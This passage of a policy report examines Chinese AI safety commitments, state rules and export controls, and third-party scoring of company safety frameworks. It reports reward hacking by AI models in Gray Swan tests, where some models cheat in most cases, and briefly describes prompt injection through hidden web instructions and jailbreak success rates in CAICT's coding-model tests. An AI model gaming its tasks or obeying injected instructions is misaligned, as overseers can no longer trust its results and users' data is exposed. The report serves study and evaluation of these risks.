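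The Framework has seven promises in the same form as the original six, whereas a work plan would normally contain tasks, dates and the people responsible for them. It does not look like a new round of company signatures either, because its opening names the association's members as the ones launching it, and the association's founding members include no commercial AI developers. The accompanying announcement said that CAICT would work with the signatory companies to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. CAICT's 2026 report counts 22 signatories for the December 2024 commitments but gives no such count for the Framework.

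The most likely explanation is that CAICT revised the text and expected existing signatories to follow it without asking them to sign again. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence about its intentions, and no company is on record as having accepted the new promise on misuse.

### Separate promises on agents

AIIA addressed agents again in early February 2026, when thirteen Chinese companies signed safety commitments on them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports the signing but doesn't name the companies or give the terms, so it is hard to tell whether these commitments go further than those of 2024.

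OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China, and in March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. AIIA responded by collecting good practices from the cloud companies that host such agents and by running security tests. Working through cloud providers makes sense for a tool that thousands of people run individually, because a provider can change the settings for all its customers at once, but it has no effect on people who run agents on their own machines.

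TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a pact through the China Internet Association in July 2026, separate from the December 2024 commitments. It covers how AI agents collect, process and use personal data, not severe risks.

### CAICT's test of fifteen coding models

CAICT also tests models itself, and its most informative results concern cyberattacks. In 2025 it assessed fifteen open-weight coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They asked the models to turn written requests into code, rewrite existing code, and describe code in words.

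CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. The worst results came from written requests. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of attempts to make them rewrite code for malicious purposes.

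These are uncomfortable findings for a state-affiliated body to publish about three of China's leading developers, and they count against the view that Chinese testing ignores severe misuse. But CAICT does not say which models received which ratings. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, noted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT had anonymised most of its reported results.

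At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because eleven of the fifteen models received those ratings and DeepSeek and Zhipu supplied only six between them. The totals don't set a similar minimum for the other two companies. DeepSeek could have made both of the high-risk models or neither, and all four of Zhipu's models could be low or controllable risks.

As a result, a business choosing a model cannot avoid the two worst ones, and nobody outside CAICT and the companies can check whether later versions improved. The developers face little public pressure to fix anything, and the commitments attach no consequence to a high rating.

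Testers can download open-weight models without asking the developer, so the possible need to secure companies' cooperation is a weak reason to keep them anonymous. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) named both the developer and the model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark. Companies register to take part and receive certificates afterwards, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to register.

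### Convergence, or a different idea of safety?

Singer read the Chinese commitments as evidence that leading developers in China and the West were coming to agree on the need for safeguards. He concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired them directly, because the two texts used similar and sometimes identical language. He also saw a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

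Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, called this convergence imagined. He argued that Chinese officials use "AI safety" primarily to mean the political security of the state. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to government standards for chatbots that list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. Sample test questions linked to those standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville argued that signatories who promise to red-team their models probably mean this kind of testing.

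He supported the argument with a small experiment, asking models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and only made statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some and also praised official initiatives. Three answers to one question are weak evidence about the companies' safety work in general, but they show that political control affects the models of companies that signed the commitments.

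The text supports Singer's reading more directly. Its provisions on safety teams, red-teaming before release, disclosure of limitations and research on frontier systems all have counterparts in the Seoul commitments or in Western companies' practice. The commitments do not mention political content or socialist values. In the Chinese wording, the pledge to prevent "unauthorized outputs" concerns models leaking trade secrets, private information and files that users have uploaded, although the English phrase could suggest censorship.

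Colville's argument depends on the text not saying which dangers companies should test their models for. A company could therefore satisfy the second promise with a bank of political questions. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes it easy to put both kinds of testing under one heading. CAICT partly agrees with Colville, observing in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

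The two readings are less opposed than they first appear, because a company can test for political content and for cyberattacks with the same team and methods. Singer is right about the procedures, but as Colville argues, shared procedures do not guarantee shared aims. How far China and the West agree on severe risks has to be judged separately for each risk. On cyberattacks, CAICT has run tests and published worrying results. On weapons, Yu Xiaohui warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear arms, but CAICT's report four months later did not discuss this danger. In the same report, CAICT gave loss of control of highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term.

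## What Chinese law and state guidance ask of developers

The December 2024 pledges let each company decide which dangers to test for and whether to hold a model back. This arguably matters less in China than elsewhere, because Chinese developers also answer to the state.

The argument is that company safety frameworks would add little in China. Western companies wrote theirs when no law made them manage severe risks, so the frameworks filled a gap. Chinese officials can summon a company's managers, refuse permission for a launch or order a product offline, and a company cannot rewrite a regulator's decision as Anthropic rewrote its own policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*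 (2026) describes a system that relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

The argument is right about the state's power, but whether that power can replace a safety framework depends on whether officials require developers to look for severe dangers and whether anyone has decided what happens when a developer finds one.

### Registration of public AI services

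The strictest check applies to services for the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company submits its security assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. Provincial officials review the file before the CAC does.

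A February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

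To pass the tests, a company needs at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third bank contains harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. TC260 added this bank to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

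The 31 risks do not include the ability to help someone break into a network or build a weapon. A chatbot that could write working attack code might therefore pass if it handled the political and other listed questions well. In the same document, TC260 advises companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. A draft national standard that followed in May did not specify long-term risks, according to the talk *AI Policy in China*.

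Registration also does not cover every important developer or every important stage of a model's development and use. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company is still training or using only in-house. Publishing weights for foreigners to download does not by itself count as offering such a service. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China and have to register it, but registration does not control the copies abroad.

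The system shows that China can set pass marks that developers must meet before a launch, which is more than the Seoul commitments achieved. So far, officials have used it mainly to control content.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

A revision to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal, because it creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address risks such as misuse for cyberattacks. The clause also fits China's wider practice of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

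Ethics review can begin earlier in a project than registration does. In 2023 China adopted a review procedure for science and technology in general, and the April 2026 measures apply it to AI. Under the 2023 rules, an institution's own ethics committee reviews sensitive projects, and outside experts re-examine those on a short list of riskier types. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, and algorithms able to mobilise public opinion.

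A committee that can turn down a project is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the safety boards inside American companies. It has a similar weakness because the company appoints its members. The 2023 list does not mention a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help design a pathogen, so a committee could have followed the procedure without asking about either.

### The Governance Framework, from version 2.0 to 3.0

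Severe risks are much more prominent in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and uses these yearly updates to keep its influence. Contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and government-linked technical bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took this range of contributors as a sign that the framework might become a foundation for later policy.

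Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The first version discussed AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. In the preface to version 3.0 (2026), the committee says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. Preventing loss of control is one of version 3.0's five principles, and the longest of its three appendices is about managing the risks of agents.

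Other officials have been more specific. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reported. A policy that CAC and two other government bodies issued in May names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the final standard includes tests that agents must pass before release, it could partly serve as a safety framework, though only for agents.

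Biological misuse gets less attention. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that extremists could use models to learn about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. CAC raised the biological danger again shortly before version 3.0 appeared, according to Concordia AI (2026). But the preface to version 3.0 focuses on automated cyberattacks and self-improving models and does not mention biology. China's 2025 arms control white paper discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but Concordia AI noted that it left out AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction.

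Version 2.0 acknowledged that people could misuse open-source models, which the Carnegie Endowment called a significant development. In response, TC260 recommended only better assessment of how security flaws spread from open models into the products built on them. That would help a business that unknowingly builds on a faulty model, but it would not stop a criminal from misusing a model that works as intended. In version 3.0, TC260 lists openness and cooperation as a principle immediately before the one on loss of control, and describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

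The Framework is guidance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes version 3.0 as a set of recommendations. Like version 2.0, it contains principles for grading risks, but a grade constrains a developer only if someone can make the developer act on it.

### Why Beijing allows open release

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". That phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, whereas some observers concluded that China had decided to back open weights whatever the risk. Webster's reading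 fits the speech better because it accounts for Xi's remarks on both.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says publishing model weights helps China make up for its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Developers around the world can improve published Chinese models without using Chinese hardware, and domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to those models. Free models also gain China influence in developing countries. At home, government offices, banks and the military can run an open model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

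Officials may also consider the risks tolerable. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because online surveillance in China would make any mass campaign traceable. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen, is more likely to change their minds. Chinese experts have also told him that American developers will probably encounter any unexpected danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. That time would help only if the danger appears at the leading companies before a Chinese model with the same ability is public, since nobody can recall published weights.

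A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another reason not to worry. He said few people have the computing power to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. His argument may hold for threats to the Chinese state, but it doesn't apply to smaller attackers elsewhere. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

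### Tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars want the rules for a model to depend on how sensitive it is. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file a notice with the authorities for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology at the core of national security would stay closed or be opened only within strict limits.

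Chen's scheme sorts models by their importance to the country. Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of prohibited releases that comes closer to a capability threshold. She would bar developers from publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would cover many good programming models, so regulators would have to specify how much of this ability is allowed.

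Neither proposal is law. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience, which Cheung and Wang take as a sign of growing support.

### The export controls of October 2026

The Commerce Ministry had meanwhile met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. RANE's *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials considered licences for both closed and open models. To keep Chinese technology in Chinese hands, they also raised the possibility of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, and of restricting funding for start-ups.

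On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Science and Technology Ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the entries, some of which would ban exports while others would require a licence. The entry that matters most for open-weight developers would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

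- the developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation, to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceeded the second threshold. The third threshold is based on rankings, which can cover overall performance, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety.

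These conditions select models for their value rather than their danger. A model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest in the world, while a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking might need none under this entry. The treatment of online access also suggests more concern with protecting technology than with preventing misuse. Developers would not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. A rival needs the weights to copy the technology, but online access is enough for someone who wants attack code.

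Other entries do have a safety purpose. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Exporting tools that find software vulnerabilities would require a licence if the tools met specified benchmarks. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that such technologies could threaten humanity's shared security if non-state actors acquired them. The draft would also ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them under biomedicine, and none of the AI entries covers a model that could help someone use them.

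ChinaTalk places the entries along a range, from those on frontier models and chip design, which mainly protect intellectual property, to those on cyber tools, which mainly protect state security. It also quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may not see these as separate motives. The distinction still matters to people outside China, who benefit from a ban on exporting attack tools but gain little safety from a licence that protects a company's training methods.

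The draft would also put few limits on most open releases. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and a company that wants to open-source a restricted model could get an automatic licence. The ministry's spokesperson said such exports could proceed after registration. Automatic licences would not apply to the banned technologies, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose model able to write attack code would count as one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Chinese law firm, expects the classification to depend partly on whether a technology is designed mainly for sensitive uses.

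The announcement's registration rule took effect at once and applies until the final catalogue is in force. Companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they decide for themselves whether a planned export is covered. They must state on the form who will receive the technology and for what purpose. An open release has no single recipient, but the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration gives officials a record of what is leaving the country, but at that speed it is unlikely to involve much testing.

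Even as a draft, the ban may have changed what companies release. Ding and Anderson report that by November Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before publication, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. These changes are the best evidence that pressure from Beijing can reduce a severe risk without any company framework. But it is hard to say how much the draft contributed. Z.ai had already delayed a release for safety reasons in August, and Alibaba had kept an earlier Qwen model closed, which Webster attributes to the company's interest in selling cloud services.

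### Can a developer leave severe risk to the state?

The table shows which of these instruments bind developers and how far each one deals with severe risk.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What it does about severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI service rules, 2023 | Yes, for public services in China | Little; the required tests concern mainly content |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | It is law but adds no duties for developers | Promises better monitoring by the state |
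| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes, as a duty to hold reviews | Depends on what a company's committee asks |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | It places duties on developers; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Covers loss of control by agents |
| Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Covers loss of control and cyberattacks in most detail |
| Export registration, October 2026 | Yes | Records exports |
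| Export control catalogue, October 2026 draft | Not yet | Would ban exports of some cyberattack tools |

The catalogue was still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it on 3 December 2026. The published texts therefore mostly fail to support the defence of the Chinese developers. The rules that impose the firmest duties contain little about severe risk, and the document that covers it most fully is not binding. Officials may give companies private instructions that fill the gap, but outsiders cannot rely on instructions they cannot see.

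The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also reject the defence on principle, calling full deference to government "complete passivity". A developer sees its model's abilities during training, months before any official does, so it is best placed to act on a dangerous result. A company that obeys the state can still decide in advance what result would make it stop, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines suggest that Beijing would not object to its publishing that decision.

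There is also a proposal for China to require frontier safety policies by law. Outsiders could then test the defence, because the state would be telling developers to name the dangers they look for and the results that would stop a release. No company would have to go first and be the only one bound by its promises. CAC already collects safety assessments from the same companies, so it could ask for a chapter on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If companies filed the policies privately, as they do under the EU's code of practice, only the regulator could hold them to their limits. The thresholds in the October draft could determine who must write a policy. They are a poor guide to which models are dangerous, but they identify the developers close enough to the frontier to need one.

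## How the published frameworks and practices score

Chinese rules do not yet replace a safety framework, so developers' voluntary commitments and practices still matter. METR's checklist records which elements a framework contains, but not how firmly the company commits to acting on them. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have both tried to measure this commitment. SaferAI scored only the documents, while the Institute's grades also covered the models' behaviour and the companies' conduct.

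### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. It used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is close to the limit;
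- risk treatment: which safeguards it will apply, and how it will check that they work;
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge or audit them.

A framework can score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. It scores 0% if it does not mention a practice, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 75% if it covers it in substantial detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked that they had treated all the companies alike.

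One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. Meta scored 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It set a numerical limit for misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and set no limit for models that pursue goals their developer did not intend.

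To do well on this criterion, a company only has to name the outcome it wants to avoid, which doesn't commit it to any particular decision. Another criterion covers how probable such an outcome may become before the risk is too high, and no company scored above 10% on it.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
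| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
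| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. SaferAI took its criteria from nuclear power, aviation and other industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so it is too early to expect an AI company to come near 100%. A fairer yardstick is 54%, three times the median, which a framework would score if it copied the best provision AI companies already have on each criterion.

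On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and commits to yearly outside audits. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and Naver gives the final decision to its board or a risk management committee. These examples weaken the excuse that only a leading company has the resources to plan for severe risks. But SaferAI also suggests that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are under less pressure to carry out their promises.

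G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. METR also found G42's framework unusually complete.

Cohere placed last partly because its framework focuses on insecure code and discrimination, which earn little credit under SaferAI's criteria. Cohere left out models that act or replicate on their own, arguing that research on these dangers still lacks mature methods and clear threat models.

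Even the best frameworks leave large gaps. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. A developer that has not published a framework would therefore commit to little by copying a typical one, although outsiders could then hold it to those written commitments.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

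The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers fewer companies but a wider range of evidence. The Institute gathered material up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

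Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Framework grade | Has its own framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
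| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and a D- begins at 0.7. xAI failed by 0.05, and slightly higher marks from one or two reviewers might have raised it to a D-. Mistral and DeepSeek failed by wider margins. The large gap in the table is between Google DeepMind and Meta, and every open-weight specialist scored below it.

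In the framework domain, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The two assessments are therefore not independent, though they disagree in places. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind. They praised how it matched security levels to model capabilities and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks.

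### What the grades measure

The Institute relies mainly on public information, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their weights from theft because they rarely disclose enough.

A 35-question survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. Not answering counts against a company because reviewers have less evidence to credit and because answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. The effect may be small, since Z.ai answered the survey and has almost the same overall score as Alibaba, which did not.

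Another of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This indicator tests a company's policy views more than its safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers with different priorities cannot recalculate the grades, because the reviewers used no fixed weights and the Institute keeps their individual marks confidential. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes both its weights and its scores.

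The grades also depend on the reviewers' discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI's framework a D+. Six months later the framework received a D, although xAI had not changed it since August 2025. The panel had gained a member by then, and its standards may have risen as models became more capable. Grades can shift by a step without any change in the framework, so a one-step difference between two companies means little.

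The framework grades of the Chinese companies are harder to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all lack a framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba because they have dedicated safety teams. Alibaba had received an F in the winter edition, so it improved its framework grade without publishing a framework. These grades partly measure how a company organises its safety work, not only whether it has committed to act at a threshold.

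The evidence given to reviewers may also have made all three companies look slightly better than they should. The Institute's grading sheets quote the July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments, which added a promise on misuse, but the companies signed the December 2024 version. The error probably changed little, since one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

The framework grade is more useful than the overall grade for comparing companies' plans for severe risks, because the overall grade also reflects matters such as watermarking, privacy and whistleblowing. xAI, for example, ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, but its framework grade is one step higher than theirs because it has at least published a framework.

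### Unsafe conduct or poor disclosure?

SaferAI warns that its scores may underrate a company with good private practices and overrate one that writes a detailed framework but does not follow it. The Institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because regulators there have different expectations. So a low grade does not by itself show that a company is careless.

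Disclosure is also separate from planning for severe risks. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, that scores what companies reveal about their main models. In the 2025 edition, IBM received 95 points out of 100, although it has published only a partial substitute for a safety framework. xAI received 14. Meta and DeepSeek also scored low despite releasing weights, which suggests that companies can release a model openly while disclosing little about it.

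Evidence about how models behave is a better guide to conduct than companies' own accounts. The Institute's current-harms domain depends least on those accounts because it uses outside benchmarks and reported incidents. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, well above Meta's D-. A reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on the benchmarks than the other companies, so publishing too little does not fully explain their low overall grades.

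More recent tests also match the grades only in part. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the safety start-up Gray Swan published for models working as agents. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which matches their high grades. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, although Google DeepMind has a far higher grade than xAI. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

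The order changed again when Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models were processing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following the instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia has a safety framework, but one of its open models followed them 94.3% of the time. These tests are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they suggest that the grades are better at identifying the two strongest companies than at ranking the others.

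Whether a low grade reflects conduct or disclosure therefore depends on the company. xAI, Meta and Mistral are useful to compare because Chinese regulation cannot explain their grades.

### xAI's thresholds

xAI does some of the early work of risk management well. It breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps at which its models should withhold detailed help, and SaferAI considers this the best risk modelling in any of the twelve frameworks. xAI also worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a set of harmless and restricted questions for checking a model against its threshold.

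xAI's framework is weak on what happens after a bad result, as the Institute's "non-binding" verdict suggests. xAI scored 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve, and its framework doesn't specify who decides on a release. xAI justifies leaving the decision open by arguing that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

This is partly reasonable, because benchmarks are crude and a single score should not decide every release. But a person or committee then has to weigh the score against other evidence, and xAI gives no standard for doing so.

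xAI's record does not inspire confidence that it makes these decisions well in private. It published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to SaferAI. The final framework in August left those thresholds out. xAI may have concluded that they were badly chosen, but SaferAI found no clear public explanation. The company had also committed to sharing test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

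The August version also weakened or dropped other promises. In February xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it said only that it "may" do so. It also removed its commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards.

xAI's low grade reflects its conduct as well as its poor disclosure. By June 2026, the Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material and to undress people, including minors, in images. The framework's thresholds concern much larger disasters, but a company that cannot prevent well-known abuses of its product is unlikely to handle rarer and harder ones carefully.

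### Meta's improvement

Meta came fourth in SaferAI's study, partly because it described concrete threat scenarios. In one, a model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help and steals or ransoms its data, for much less than such an attack costs on the black market. However, Meta reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario like this. A Meta model would not meet that condition if a rival had already released one that could do the same, however much damage it could do.

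Meta reasons that its framework should cover harms that nobody could cause in the same way without general-purpose AI. This focuses the framework on what the technology changes and keeps the company from treating every fact in a chemistry textbook as a danger. But this reasoning does not justify ignoring a model because another AI model is equally dangerous.

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, updated in April 2026, partly deals with this. A model now counts as high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if other models could do the same. Part of the definition of critical risk still uses the word "uniquely". The framework covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also assigns assessments to a Director of Alignment and Risk and release approval to the Chief AI Officer.

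The Institute raised Meta's framework grade from D+ to C-, and Meta moved from sixth place to fourth overall. Its score rose only from 1.10 to 1.32, but that was enough to overtake xAI and Z.ai, which had both been less than 0.1 points ahead. Meta's practices also improved. Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing, and noted that its attitude to advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle.

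Meta still has not disclosed thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and it calls for more collaboration with outside researchers in this area. Its board has no stated power over releases, the framework provides for no audit, and Meta has weakened its earlier promise to pause. Although its framework for catastrophic risks improved, Meta's current-harms grade fell from D+ to D-. The Institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military work, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

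### Mistral's defence

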